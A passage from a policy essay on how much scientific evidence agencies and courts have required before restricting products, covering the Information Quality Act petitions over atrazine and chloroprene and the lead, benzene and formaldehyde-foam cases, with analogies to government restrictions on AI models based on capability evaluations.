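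The two camps are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. In a 2025 article in *Science*, Bommasani and a larger group argued that policy should speed up the production of evidence through testing before release, more disclosure by companies and protection for outside researchers. The camps still disagree mainly about how much evidence a government needs before it restricts a model outright.

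The 2024 article does fairly well on the tobacco tests. Casper and colleagues point out that five of its 17 authors had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect, including a vice president at Meta and several company founders. A note added later says that some authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. Readers should have been told about these ties, but the omission falls short of a secretly funded campaign, and nothing suggests that the authors privately believed the opposite of what they wrote. They also named the research they wanted, although Casper and colleagues reasonably object that milestones such as "a taxonomy of risk" are too vague to tell when they have been met.

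Anyone who accepts only observed mass casualties as evidence of catastrophic risk is demanding evidence that cannot arrive in time to prevent them. Researchers can run a controlled trial of whether a model helps novices with laboratory work before anyone is hurt, but demanding one can still become a means of delay if the trial has to be repeated for each new model.

Another important difference from tobacco is that cigarette companies hid their most damaging experiments, while leading AI developers publish much of the evidence that their own products are dangerous. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, for instance, it said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people trying to make biological weapons. Some critics think such warnings serve the companies. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, said in 2023 that large technology companies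 were stoking fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models. Warnings can also advertise how powerful a product is.

If Ng is right, the problem is manufactured alarm, and the same tests can be applied in reverse. One would ask whether the company privately thinks the model is less capable than it says, whether it funds the groups that repeat its warnings, and what result would persuade it that a model is safe to release. A developer that challenges a government finding of danger may also have to explain why it published a similar conclusion in its own system card. But the government can't assume that a company's evidence against itself is reliable just because it looks like an admission.

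## Requests for correction under the Information Quality Act: atrazine and chloroprene

Federal agencies had to open their correction procedures by October 2002. The IQA prompted only about 35 requests across the government in the first year, according to the Office of Management and Budget's report to Congress, *Information Quality*, though many people had expected companies to file far more. Most requesters who wanted more than a simple fix did not get it, and the petitions over atrazine and chloroprene show what agencies did instead.

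### The record in numbers

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, gives the fullest picture in two reviews, *Information Quality Act* (2006) and its follow-up, *Information Quality Act* (2015).

| | GAO, fiscal years 2003–2004, substantive requests | GAO, fiscal years 2010–2014, all requests posted by 16 agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 80 | 87 |
| Who filed | 44 businesses and trade groups, 22 nonprofit and advocacy groups, 10 citizens, 4 government bodies | 50 trade associations and advocacy groups, 16 citizens, 13 businesses, 6 local governments, 2 unknown |
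| Corrected in full or in part | 22 | 26 (11 in full) |
| Not corrected | 48 | 59 |
| Undecided when GAO counted | 10 | 2 |
| Appeals | 39, of which 8 led to changes | 19, of which none had led to a change |

In both periods, agencies changed something in about 31% of the requests they had decided. That figure overstates the procedure's success because GAO counted a clarified sentence as a partial correction, and in such cases the agency typically left the underlying data unchanged. This helps explain why Greenwood's 2005 count included no fully successful requests. The later period also includes 18 administrative requests, such as one from a citizen who had noticed patent images under the wrong number.

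The counts of requests received differ much more. For fiscal year 2003, OMB's total is about 35 and GAO's is 42, because officials disagreed about which disputes were substantive and which were minor. Another total, more than 24,600, includes 24,433 requests to amend flood insurance maps. The Federal Emergency Management Agency had logged these as IQA requests, although people had been sending it such requests for years. The next year it went back to its old procedure for maps, and the government-wide total fell to 62. Three of the requests among GAO's 80 appear twice because they went to two agencies each. GAO also gives two figures for successful appeals, seven and eight, apparently because only one of its tables includes an appeal to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Agencies' websites are no more reliable. For 2010 to 2014, the Department of Agriculture posted three requests but reported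 eight to OMB.

Businesses and trade groups filed over half of the substantive requests in the first two years. Industry's share for the later period can't be calculated from GAO's table, because it puts oil producers' associations in the same category as a cycling group.

Most agencies promised an answer within 60 to 90 days. In the first year they took more than five months to answer eight requests, and GAO found that substantive cases could take from a month to more than two years. One group of property owners' associations waited 146 days for EPA's first answer about water billing in apartment buildings, then another 323 days for EPA to reject its appeal.

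Successful requests tended to identify a specific error. The Chemical Products Corporation challenged the summary of a draft federal study on whether the chemical anthraquinone causes cancer. The Department of Health and Human Services refused at first, but on appeal it removed the summary from its website because the sample contained a contaminant that had probably influenced the results. OMB Watch's *Docket of Data Quality Petitions* (2005), kept by a group critical of the act, shows that this took almost ten months. An environmental group won a bigger correction from the Fish and Wildlife Service, which suspended a draft conservation strategy for the Florida panther after the group pointed out errors in the research on the animal's habitat. A developer who can show that test questions leaked into a model's training data would have a complaint much like the one about the contaminated sample.

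Requests have stayed rare. A former head of OMB's regulatory office told GAO that the act lost most of its momentum once courts held they could not review agencies' refusals. EPA received 21 requests in the five years to 2014, or about four a year. Its file number for an October 2019 request is 19004, which suggests it was the fourth that year, so the pace had probably not changed much.

### Atrazine and the demand for a validated test

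Atrazine is a weedkiller that American corn growers use heavily. In April 2002 EPA published an ecological risk assessment of it, as part of a review that would decide whether farmers could keep using it and under what conditions. In November the Kansas Corn Growers Association, the Triazine Network (a coalition of farm groups), and Jim Tozzi's Center for Regulatory Effectiveness asked EPA to correct six pages of the assessment.

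Those pages discussed whether atrazine affects hormones. Tyrone Hayes, a biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, had exposed frogs to very low concentrations of atrazine and found males with extra testes or with ovarian tissue inside their testes. He suggested that atrazine activates aromatase, an enzyme that converts testosterone into oestrogen, which would also explain a tenfold drop in the males' testosterone. EPA also described a study of largemouth bass sponsored by Syngenta, atrazine's manufacturer. Hormone levels differed between exposed and unexposed fish, but they varied so much from fish to fish that the results were hard to interpret. EPA concluded that the frog findings raised concerns, that there was no conclusive evidence of harm to reproduction, and that more tests should be done.

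The petitioners said little about the details of these experiments. The Center for Regulatory Effectiveness' *Request for Correction of Information Contained in the Atrazine Environmental Risk Assessment* (2002) argued from OMB's guidelines, which require information to be reliable. EPA belonged to a committee of federal agencies which had written that a new test method must be validated "to determine its reliability and relevance for its proposed use" before anyone uses it to support a regulatory decision. Validation includes showing how much a method's results vary within one laboratory and between laboratories. EPA had admitted that it had not yet approved any of its proposed tests for hormone effects in wildlife. The petitioners concluded that EPA should say that there was "no reliable evidence" that atrazine causes such effects in the environment, and that there could be none until somebody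 had validated a test.

The conclusion goes well beyond the premises. The lack of a validated test is a good reason to trust a result less, but an unvalidated test can still give the right answer. The argument also wasn't specific to atrazine. As OMB Watch's *Data Quality's First Test* pointed out, it would disqualify every study of hormone disruption by any chemical, however many times other scientists had repeated the study.

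EPA first told the petitioners that it would treat their request as a public comment on the risk assessment. In March 2003, Frankenberry, Lin and colleagues (2003) gave a detailed answer in *EPA Response to Comments from Syngenta and its Contractors*. They denied that EPA had said atrazine "causes endocrine effects" and said it had only identified potential effects that needed study. This was only partly right, because EPA had also written that the bass study "has demonstrated that technical grade atrazine affects" a male hormone. The revised assessment contained what they called "minor editorial changes" to remove any ambiguity.

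Frankenberry and colleagues conceded nothing on validation. Under its pesticide regulations, EPA does not reject data merely because the researchers did not follow its suggested protocols. It looks at sample size, replication and controls, and treats validation as one consideration in deciding how much weight a study deserves. Frankenberry and colleagues also declined to write the sentence that the petitioners wanted, replying that EPA had no evidence "to state that there is no reliable evidence". But they postponed the question of reproducibility until an outside panel had met, noting that EPA had not determined that the studies were influential information. Agencies were generally reluctant to use that label and applied it to only eight requests in the first year. The Office of Management and Budget reported that this was partly because of worries among their legal staff.

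Both sides welcomed parts of EPA's January 2003 interim decision on atrazine. EPA said that hormone disruption was not at that time a "regulatory endpoint", meaning an effect on which it would base restrictions, and that more definitive testing should follow once suitable protocols existed. In the Center for Regulatory Effectiveness' *EPA Acts on Atrazine Data Quality Petition* (2003), the petitioners announced that EPA had changed its position and that its response set a precedent. OMB Watch thought that EPA had refused to be silenced, but disliked the suggestion that testing should wait for protocols. The petition probably changed EPA's wording more than its plans. EPA had already asked for more testing in April 2002, and an agreement with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had sued it, required it to address the new frog data by October 2003.

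The outside panel met in June 2003. EPA (2003) later reported that it had reviewed 17 laboratory and field studies and found that none fully controlled for the animals' environment and care. Results were inconsistent between studies, and the effects did not increase steadily with dose. The panel agreed that the evidence was enough to form the hypothesis that atrazine affects frogs' sexual development, but not enough to confirm or refute it.

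The petitioners got much of what they wanted, but for a better reason than the one they had given. EPA and its panel read the studies and explained what was wrong with them, whereas a rule against unvalidated tests would have let them reject the studies without doing so. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Chemical Industry Pressures EPA to Protect Herbicide, not Wildlife* correctly describes the petition as an attempt to cast doubt on independent research, but there were also real grounds for doubting that research.

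In 2007 EPA concluded that atrazine does not harm the sexual development of frogs. It relied mainly on a large new experiment, funded by Syngenta, that was run in two laboratories and designed to address criticisms of the earlier work. Hayes continued to report effects, and the dispute has continued through several rounds of review. Tozzi's Center for Regulatory Effectiveness complained about a newer assessment in its *CRE Alert on IQA Violations in EPA's Ecological Risk Assessment for Atrazine* (2019), adding that it had seen no reply to any public comment in the three years since the comment period closed. EPA (2020) moved that complaint into the comment process too. In May 2026 the Center for Biological Diversity (2026) and two other groups, on the opposite side from Tozzi's centre, gave notice that they would sue EPA over atrazine for failing to carry out duties under the Clean Water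 Act.

A developer could easily adapt the 2002 atrazine argument. No official body has validated a test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon, so a developer might ask the government to declare that there is no reliable evidence that any model can. EPA's answer would mostly work here. OMB's guidelines call for sound methods rather than officially validated ones, and the lack of validation affects how much weight a result deserves.

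The comparison has limits, some of which favour the testers. A frog's deformed testes might have several causes, including the water in its tank, so a researcher has to rule out the others before blaming atrazine. A single genuine break-in by an AI agent doesn't require ruling out other causes, even if nobody has validated the exercise. Validation matters much more for claims that an agent can't do something and for predictions about what would happen outside the laboratory. EPA also had two advantages that an AI testing centre lacks. A regulation expressly let it weigh unvalidated studies, and it could wait from 2003 to 2007 for a better experiment because atrazine didn't change in those four years.

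### Chloroprene and the alternative model

Denka Performance Elastomer filed a much more technical petition. In 2015 this mostly Japanese-owned company bought a factory in LaPlace, Louisiana, that made neoprene, the synthetic rubber used in wetsuits, and released chloroprene, the chemical neoprene is made from. Weeks later, EPA published estimates of the health risks of air pollution across the country. The estimated cancer risk in the neighbourhood beside the factory was among the highest. That estimate depended heavily on one number from EPA's 2010 review of chloroprene.

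That number is the unit risk, the extra lifetime chance of cancer for each microgram of chloroprene in a cubic metre of air. EPA had set it at 5 × 10⁻⁴, so a person who breathed 0.2 micrograms per cubic metre for a lifetime would have an extra risk of 1 in 10,000 (0.2 × 5 × 10⁻⁴), about the highest that EPA generally considers acceptable.

The evidence behind the number came mainly from mice. In a federal study published in 1998, mice that inhaled chloroprene developed tumours in many organs. The lowest dose was 12.8 parts per million, or about 46,000 micrograms per cubic metre, more than 200,000 times the level that concerned EPA in LaPlace. EPA fitted a curve to the mouse data and extended it in a straight line to lower doses, which gave a unit risk of about 3 × 10⁻⁴ for adults. It then adjusted for children, assuming that exposure does ten times as much damage in the first two years of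 life and three times as much in the next 14. Over a 70-year life, the average multiplier is (2 × 10 + 14 × 3 + 54 × 1)/70 ≈ 1.66, which brings the unit risk to about 5 × 10⁻⁴.

Denka's first request for correction, in June 2017, challenged several of these steps, but focused on metabolism. Chloroprene probably does most of its damage after the body has turned it into a more reactive compound. Mice do this much faster than people, so their lungs receive a larger dose of the harmful compound from the same air. Denka's consultants at the firm Ramboll estimated the difference with a physiologically based pharmacokinetic model, a set of equations that tracks a chemical as it moves through the organs and breaks down. They calculated a unit risk of 3.2 × 10⁻⁶, 156 times lower than EPA's. By that estimate, a person could breathe about 31 micrograms per cubic metre, instead of 0.2, before reaching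 a risk of 1 in 10,000. Denka also cited an industry-funded study of more than 12,000 workers at four factories, which had found no clear excess of cancer deaths. EPA had considered that study in 2010. One of the study's limitations is that workers are generally healthier than the rest of the population, which can hide a modest risk.

EPA refused the request in January 2018, saying that its 2010 review had followed its guidelines and that nothing published since then justified a new review. In 2010 it had looked at an earlier version of the metabolic model and decided not to use it, partly because there was too little data to check the model's predictions. EPA was now asking for validation, whereas in the atrazine dispute industry had demanded it and EPA had replied that evidence can be useful without validation. The two positions are compatible, since EPA had used the frog studies only to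 identify a question while Denka wanted its model to replace an established number, but an agency that changes its demands in this way needs to explain why.

The dispute became more productive after Denka appealed. Ramboll revised the model, EPA's scientists checked its code, and outside experts reviewed it in 2020. The experts disagreed about how well it worked. One of the hardest problems was estimating how fast human lungs break down chloroprene, because laboratories could barely detect this activity in human lung tissue. Denka filed a second request in July 2021. EPA rejected it in March 2022, saying the model was still too uncertain, and later rejected Denka's appeal. EPA took about seven months to reject the first request and eight to reject the second, well over the 120-day limit that Vought's memorandum set in 2019.

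Denka's petition identified the disputed number and the steps in the calculation that it thought were wrong, supplied an alternative method that EPA could run itself, and showed how much the answer would change. The corn growers had offered nothing like this. A petition like Denka's about an AI evaluation would include rescored transcripts and the new scoring code.

It failed partly because offering a good alternative isn't enough. EPA had said so in one of its first answers under the act, to a barium producer that had submitted its own risk assessment and a peer review it had paid for. EPA replied that the company had offered another reading of the science without showing that EPA's reading broke the guidelines. According to the Office of Management and Budget, agencies usually refused serious requests on the ground that a reasonable scientist could interpret the evidence as they had. OMB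 suggested in its report that such petitioners would do better to complain about how an agency had treated uncertainty. That seems good advice, because an agency can fairly easily defend its choice between two plausible models, but it is harder to defend publishing a single number with no sign of that choice.

Although its requests failed, Denka got an expert review of its model at EPA's expense and a written record of EPA's objections, and both were useful when the dispute reached court. In February 2023 the federal government sued Denka under the Clean Air Act's provision on imminent and substantial danger to public health. It alleged that average levels of chloroprene near the factory were up to 14 times the 0.2 micrograms derived from the 2010 number. Denka answered that the number was wrong and that the company had already cut its emissions by about 85%. EPA also relied on the number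 in a 2024 rule on chemical plant emissions, which covered ethylene oxide too.

No judge decided whether the number was right. The trial was due in 2025, but the Justice Department dropped the case that March. It tied the decision to President Trump's campaign against diversity programmes and did not endorse Denka's science. Two months later Denka announced that it was suspending production at LaPlace indefinitely.

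### Why courts do not review refusals

A petitioner who loses the internal appeal usually cannot get a court to review the decision. Judges have given different reasons for this, and some rulings leave more room for a future lawsuit than others.

The Salt Institute, a trade association, and the US Chamber of Commerce brought the best-known case. In May 2003 they challenged statements by the National Institutes of Health that eating less salt would lower anyone's blood pressure, and asked to see subgroup results from a federally funded trial. The agency refused twice. According to OMB Watch, the two groups sued in March 2004 and the district court dismissed the case that November. It held that the IQA gives private parties no right to sue. It also held that the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on court review of agencies, did not allow review of the refusal, because the refusal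 had no legal consequences and the guidelines left the matter to the agency's discretion.

In 2006 the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal for lack of standing. To sue in federal court, a plaintiff must have suffered an injury to an interest that the law protects. The court held that the IQA gives no one a legal right to information or to its correctness, so refusing a request injures no such interest, even if the information is wrong.

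Prime Time International, a cigar company, lost in the D.C. Circuit in 2010 for a narrower reason. It disputed how the Department of Agriculture had calculated what it owed to a fund for former tobacco growers. The court held that calculating a company's bill was an adjudicative process, which OMB's guidelines do not cover. It did not say that petitioners can never sue. Tozzi's centre was encouraged, reasoning that the judges would hardly have interpreted the guidelines if nobody could enforce them. The same court weakened that reading in 2015, when it observed in a case about EPA's air quality decisions that almost every court to consider the question had found that the IQA creates no rights for third parties.

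Later in 2015 the Ninth Circuit decided a case brought by W. Scott Harkonen, a former drug company executive whom a jury had convicted of fraud over a misleading press release about a clinical trial. He had asked the Justice Department to correct its own press release about his conviction. The court upheld the department's refusal because OMB's guidelines exclude press releases, and it found that exclusion a reasonable reading of a term Congress had not defined. This resolved his claim, so the court did not decide whether any petitioner could obtain review.

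In both narrower rulings, the judges deferred to OMB's interpretation of the act. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court told courts to interpret statutes for themselves. A company could now argue that an agency disseminates information when it issues a press release, regardless of OMB's interpretation. But under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still leave some details to an agency, and it expressly told OMB to write these guidelines. The exclusions would probably survive, and the company would still have to overcome the Fourth Circuit's reasoning on standing.

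Courts do review scientific findings that themselves have legal effects. In a 2001 case, Tozzi and a maker of plastic medical products challenged the government's decision to list dioxin as a known human carcinogen. The D.C. Circuit agreed to hear the case because the listing, unlike EPA's report on secondhand smoke, triggered duties under other regulations. It then ruled for the government on the science.

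The argument for letting courts review refusals starts with the text of the IQA. Congress told agencies to let affected persons "seek and obtain" correction, and "obtain" means little if an agency may refuse for a bad reason. American law also presumes that people can challenge an agency's decisions in court unless Congress says otherwise. The Washington Legal Foundation's point about damage to businesses also applies, because a company would otherwise have no chance to challenge the information in court if the agency never regulates. Supporters can also point to the 19 appeals from 2010 to 2014, none of which had changed an agency's decision by the time of GAO's count, although this might only mean that the petitions were weak.

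Opponents reply that Congress addressed its instructions to OMB and the agencies, and gave judges no standard for deciding when information is good enough. Their more practical worry is that lawsuits would paralyze agencies, which publish vast amounts of information, any sentence of which could be challenged. Answering a request can be expensive even if nobody sues. Officials at several agencies told GAO that one could cost "many thousands of dollars", because biologists, toxicologists and engineers have to stop their other work to answer it. An agency that expected to defend each answer in court might publish less, or later. If the agency eventually regulates, a company can challenge the evidence at that point.

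The reply is convincing for preliminary or minor findings, but much less so for something as influential as the secondhand smoke report. Congress could address much of the worry about paralysis by limiting review to influential information, and to whether the agency had answered the petitioner's specific objections. Under such a law, Denka could have asked a judge whether EPA had addressed its point about mouse metabolism. The judge would not have chosen between the two models, and Denka might well have lost, since EPA had responded to that point at length.

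### What the order on "gold standard science" added

President Trump's executive order of May 2025 gave petitioners new standards to cite but no new way to challenge agencies in court. It says that federal science should be reproducible, transparent, open about error and uncertainty, collaborative and interdisciplinary, sceptical of its own findings and assumptions, designed to test hypotheses that could turn out false, subject to unbiased peer review, accepting of negative results, and free of conflicts of interest. Few scientists would object to these as aims, but they are harder to apply as conditions that each piece of evidence must meet. For instance, nobody can rerun decades of exposure around a factory, and the best study of frogs and atrazine had a clear conflict of interest.

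The provision on worst-case assumptions matters more to disputes like Denka's. Under it, agencies should rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary assumptions and scenarios" only if the law requires it or if these are otherwise pertinent to the decision. One of the order's examples is a climate scenario in which the world burns more coal than is thought to be recoverable. A company in Denka's position could use this provision to challenge the assumption that someone breathes the air in one place for 70 years. EPA could answer that the Clean Air Act requires it to consider the most exposed person. An AI developer could make a similar complaint about testers who switch off a model's safeguards or spend heavily on elicitation. But if the test is meant to find out what a determined attacker could get from the model, that scenario is pertinent, and the exception seems to cover it.

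Each agency enforces the order itself, so a petitioner has no independent judge. The agency's head designates a senior appointee to oversee the handling of alleged violations, who can have information corrected and refer employees for discipline. Thousands of scientists signed an open letter against the order in 2025, largely because a political appointee could use this power to overrule findings that the administration disliked. The older procedure also lacked an independent judge, and the office that had produced the information often made the first decision on a request.

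The White House science office issued guidance in June 2025, and agencies had until late August to report how they would carry out the order. Much of the National Institutes of Health's plan, for example, concerns replication studies, data sharing and training. These measures may well improve future research, but they don't set how strong a petitioner's objection must be before the agency has to change a published finding.

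Any later president can also revoke the order without asking Congress. The House's *Information Quality Assurance Act* would put related duties into a statute, which only Congress could repeal.

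## How much proof courts have required: lead, benzene, formaldehyde foam and ethylene oxide

A company can rarely get a court to review a refusal under the IQA, but it can sue once an agency uses the disputed evidence in a binding rule. Judges then start with the statute behind the rule, because its wording determines what the agency has to find. One statute lets an agency act on whatever "will endanger" health, while another requires an "unreasonable risk of injury". The standard of review, either arbitrary-and-capricious or substantial evidence, determines how closely the judges check that finding.

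In four well-known cases about chemicals, agencies won in 1976 (lead) and 2024 (ethylene oxide) despite large gaps in their evidence. They lost in 1980 (benzene) and 1983 (formaldehyde foam), although nobody doubted that benzene caused cancer.

### Leaded petrol and the power to act on danger

Refiners began adding lead to petrol in 1923 to let engines run at higher compression. By the early 1970s about 90% of American petrol contained it, and cars produced about 90% of the lead in the air. The Clean Air Act allowed EPA to control a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In 1973 EPA decided that lead from cars presented "a significant risk of harm" to people in cities, especially children, and told refiners to cut the lead in petrol over five years to an average of half a gram per gallon.

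Lead is poisonous in large amounts, but EPA could not isolate the harm from lead in petrol. People also got lead from food, some children ate flakes of old paint, and lead in the blood looks the same whatever its source. EPA took 40 micrograms per 100 grams of blood as a warning level, half the level doctors regarded as unequivocal poisoning. It then calculated how much lead a "standard man" would absorb from city air. In surveys, blood lead rose with air lead within cities but not consistently between them, perhaps because diets differed. Two small experiments that accounted for diet gave results close to EPA's calculation. For children, EPA also relied on a hypothesis that lead settled in street dust and that toddlers swallowed the dust.

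Ethyl Corporation and other companies argued that "will endanger" required proof of actual harm, or at least probable harm, and that lead from petrol had to be dangerous "in and of itself". A three-judge panel set the rules aside, but the full D.C. Circuit reheard the case, and five of its nine judges upheld the rules in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976).

Judge J. Skelly Wright, who wrote for the majority, began with the ordinary meaning of "endanger". A hurricane endangers a town even if it then misses. Elsewhere in the same act, Congress let EPA list certain pollutants only if they had "an adverse effect" on health, which showed that Congress explicitly required actual harm when it wanted to. Wright concluded that the fuel provision was precautionary, meaning that EPA could act before the harm happened. He was interpreting one statute, whereas EU law has a general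 precautionary principle.

Wright also refused to set a minimum probability of harm. Danger depends on both the probability of harm and its severity, so the public can be in danger from "a lesser risk of a greater harm". He cited another court's ruling that allowed regulation of asbestos-like mining waste in Lake Superior on an unproved theory that the waste caused cancer. By this reasoning, if a harm is ten times as severe, a tenth of the probability is enough to justify action. That would greatly help an agency worried about an engineered pandemic. But it would also justify acting on almost any fear if the feared harm were severe enough, so the agency would still need real evidence about probability, and Wright ruled out "hunches or wild guesses".

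Wright answered the "in and of itself" argument with an example. If someone took in 30 micrograms of lead from air and another 30 from food, neither amount would be dangerous alone, but the total of 60 would be. AI developers make an argument similar to the one Wright was answering when they say that a model adds little to what textbooks and search engines already provide. His example only partly answers that argument, because EPA still had to show that lead from petrol added significantly to people's total exposure.

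The case also shows how arbitrary-and-capricious review works. Wright said judges must study the evidence, here a record of more than 10,000 pages, closely enough to understand what the agency used and what it rejected. They must then uphold the decision if it has "a rational basis in the evidence", even if they disagree with it. He admitted that the court might also have upheld a decision not to regulate. He judged the studies together, because several inconclusive studies that point the same way can justify a conclusion that none of them could justify alone.

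Later research found that lead harms children's brains at a small fraction of EPA's warning level of 40 micrograms. In 1977 Congress made the precautionary reading explicit by changing "will endanger" to "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger".

### Benzene and the finding of significant risk

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) seemed to have an even stronger statute. For toxic materials, it had to set the standard that "most adequately assures, to the extent feasible", that no worker suffers material harm, even if exposed throughout their working life. But another section defined a standard as something "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". In 1978 OSHA cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million (ppm) to 1 ppm.

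Benzene causes leukaemia at high exposures, but there was little evidence about exposures below 10 ppm. The best evidence came from Dow Chemical, which found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers when it expected 0.2. Chance would produce three or more deaths in about one study in 900 (1 − e^(−0.2)(1 + 0.2 + 0.02) ≈ 0.001). The three workers had apparently never breathed more than 9 ppm. But they had probably worked with other suspect chemicals, and none of Dow's more heavily exposed workers had died of leukaemia.

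OSHA mostly relied instead on a general policy of assuming that a carcinogen had no safe level unless someone proved otherwise, then setting the limit as low as industry could manage. The oil industry objected that OSHA had shown no real benefit. The rule would cost about $266 million for equipment and up to $205 million in first-year running costs, and would reduce exposure for about 35,000 workers. An industry witness calculated that it would prevent at most two cancer deaths every six years.

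In *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually known as the Benzene case, the Supreme Court ruled against OSHA five to four, with no majority opinion. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for a plurality that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", since people drive cars and breathe city air without calling either unsafe. OSHA therefore had to find that the existing benzene limit left workers at significant risk and that the new limit would reduce that risk, which it had not done. Justice William Rehnquist cast the fifth vote because he thought Congress had unconstitutionally left a basic policy choice to OSHA.

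Stevens also wrote that OSHA had to show that it was "at least more likely than not" that long-term exposure to 10 ppm posed a significant risk. This standard applied to whether the risk was significant, so OSHA did not have to show that any worker would probably get leukaemia. Stevens gave a one-in-a-billion chance of death as an example of an insignificant risk, and said that a reasonable person might well consider one in a thousand significant. The requirement was not "a mathematical straitjacket". OSHA needed nothing close to scientific certainty, and it could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. Only three justices joined this part of the opinion, so it was not binding, though it has been very influential.

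OSHA might have passed this test on the industry's own figures. Two deaths every six years among the witness's roughly 30,000 workers is a yearly risk of 2/(6 × 30,000), or about 1 in 90,000. Over a 45-year career, that is 1 in 2,000, which is much closer to Stevens's example of a significant risk than to his example of an insignificant one. Stevens considered whether OSHA might have thought saving two lives was enough. But OSHA had never made that finding, and a court judges a rule by the reasons the agency gave for it.

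Thurgood Marshall wrote for the four dissenters, who feared that the new requirement would leave OSHA unable to act whenever scientists could not measure a risk. Benzene-induced leukaemia can take more than 20 years to appear, and few employers had measured exposures that long ago, so nobody could soon find out how dangerous 5 ppm was. In the meantime, workers would bear the risk that this level was harmful. Marshall would have accepted well-reasoned expert testimony as substantial evidence where direct evidence was unavailable.

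Later events partly support both sides. In 1987 OSHA reissued the 1 ppm limit with numerical risk estimates, and it is still in force. The ruling had delayed the limit by nine years but did not prevent it. But Marshall's fear came true for workers in cottonseed mills. According to a Justice Department brief, the medical experts unanimously recommended health monitoring for them. In 1985 OSHA nevertheless decided there was "not sufficient evidence of significant risk" to lower exposure limits.

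An AI agency would repeat OSHA's mistake if it restricted every model above a certain test score on the theory that no dangerous capability is acceptable. Under a statute like OSHA's, the agency would have to say roughly how large the risk was. It would also have to show that the restriction would reduce that risk, which could be difficult if anyone could download an equally capable model from another country.

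### Formaldehyde foam: one rat study and a sample of complaints

In the 1970s installers pumped urea-formaldehyde foam into the walls of older houses to save heat. The foam gave off formaldehyde gas, sometimes for years. More than 500,000 homes had it, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) had received about 1,600 health complaints, according to CPSC's *Commission To Propose a Ban of Urea Formaldehyde Foam Insulation*. CPSC (1982) voted 4–1 to ban the foam from homes and schools. The Consumer Product Safety Act required the agency to find an "unreasonable risk of injury" and to support the finding with substantial evidence. The industry sued, and the Fifth Circuit set the ban aside in *Gulf South Insulation v. United States Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1983).

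CPSC based its cancer estimate on a rat experiment and measurements of formaldehyde in homes. In the experiment, 240 rats breathed air averaging 14.3 ppm of formaldehyde for two years, and 103 developed nasal cancer. The 1,164 homes with the foam averaged 0.08 ppm over nine years, compared with 0.03 ppm in 103 homes without it. CPSC used a computer program called Global 79 to extrapolate from the rats' exposure to the residents', and estimated that living with the foam for nine years added a cancer risk of between 0 and 51 in a million.

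The industry's best objection was that CPSC had not chosen the homes at random. In 827 of the 1,164, the occupants had complained. A Canadian survey that the industry cited found 0.054 ppm of formaldehyde in foam-insulated homes that had been the subject of inquiries, 0.040 ppm in randomly selected ones and 0.034 ppm in homes without foam. The foam therefore seemed to add 0.020 ppm in the homes with inquiries but only 0.006 ppm in the randomly selected ones. CPSC replied that the survey ignored the age of the foam, which is a fair criticism, but CPSC never explained why it had relied on complaint homes or why it hadn't tested a random sample before banning the product.

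The court's criticism of the rat study was less convincing. Chief Judge Charles Clark wrote that 20 more or 20 fewer cancers would have altered the predicted risk "drastically". In the simplest dose model, the chance of cancer at dose *d* is 1 − e^(−*bd*), where *b* measures the chemical's potency. Changing the count from 103 to 83 or 123 changes *b* by only about a quarter. This is a rough check, because Global 79 used a more flexible curve. The group of 240 animals was also large by the standards of such experiments. Extrapolating from 14.3 ppm to 0.08 ppm, and from rats to people, added much more uncertainty.

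The industry also cited 11 studies covering about 10,000 workers, none of which found a significant increase in cancer. Clark saw that these could not settle the matter either. At a risk of 51 in a million, 10,000 people would have about half an extra case of cancer in total.

The court also rejected CPSC's other finding, that the foam irritated people's eyes and lungs. Clark accepted that the complaints pointed to "a real problem", but they did not show how often it happened. An expert committee had estimated that somewhat less than 20% of people might react at 0.25 ppm, three times the average level in homes with the foam. Clark called that estimate "worth exactly nothing", partly because it did not say how severe the reactions would be. He also objected that phrases like "up to 51 in a million" gave the court nothing to review.

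Clark described substantial-evidence review as a "harder look" than arbitrary-and-capricious review, and weighed the evidence on both sides. Clark took the two main inputs to a calculation and asked whether each was good enough for it, whereas Wright had asked whether many imperfect studies together made a decision rational. Other courts see much less difference between the two standards. In 1984 Antonin Scalia, then a D.C. Circuit judge, wrote that both require the same amount of factual support. An agency's chances may therefore depend on where the company sues.

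CPSC asked for a rehearing, saying that the court had made significant factual and legal errors. CPSC's *Ban On UFFI Lifted* reports that the government's top appellate lawyer then declined to take the case to the Supreme Court, though he wrote that he did not disagree with the merit of the ban. In 2004 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified formaldehyde as a human carcinogen. This confirmed CPSC's view of the chemical, but it did not confirm the agency's estimate of how dangerous the foam was.

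### Whether AI evaluations share the foam study's defects

AI evaluations most resemble the foam study in how testers choose samples. Testers use hacking exercises that are available, can be scored by a program, and are neither trivial nor hopeless for current models. Nobody draws them at random from the attacks that criminals attempt. A 40% success rate on these exercises therefore doesn't estimate the success rate against real networks, even with the usual confidence interval. Incident reports are like the complaint homes, because people report the cases that went wrong. An agency could do better by listing, say, 500 documented intrusions, selecting 50 at random, and rebuilding those as tests before it sees any model's results.

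Relying on a single experiment is a smaller problem if the agency claims only that the model can break in. A claim about how often it succeeds is harder to support with one experiment. But testers can usually repeat an AI evaluation in days, whereas the rat study took two years, so a court might be less forgiving of an agency that did not repeat its evaluation.

The court also objected to CPSC's laboratory conditions. CPSC had measured formaldehyde from nine test panels that had spent up to a year under black plastic in an open carport, which the court thought resembled a house without heating or air conditioning. A test network with no security staff monitoring it is similarly unrealistic, and makes a model look more dangerous than it would be against a well-defended company. But many hospitals and small firms have nobody monitoring their networks either, so the agency should say which targets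 its test resembles.

The rats breathed about 180 times as much formaldehyde as an average householder with the foam. AI testers also create extreme conditions when they remove a model's safeguards or spend heavily on elicitation, but they have a better reason, because attackers will do the same if they can. The agency still needs evidence that attackers could reproduce the test conditions. If nobody outside the developer can remove the safeguards, a test without them shows little about the product on sale.

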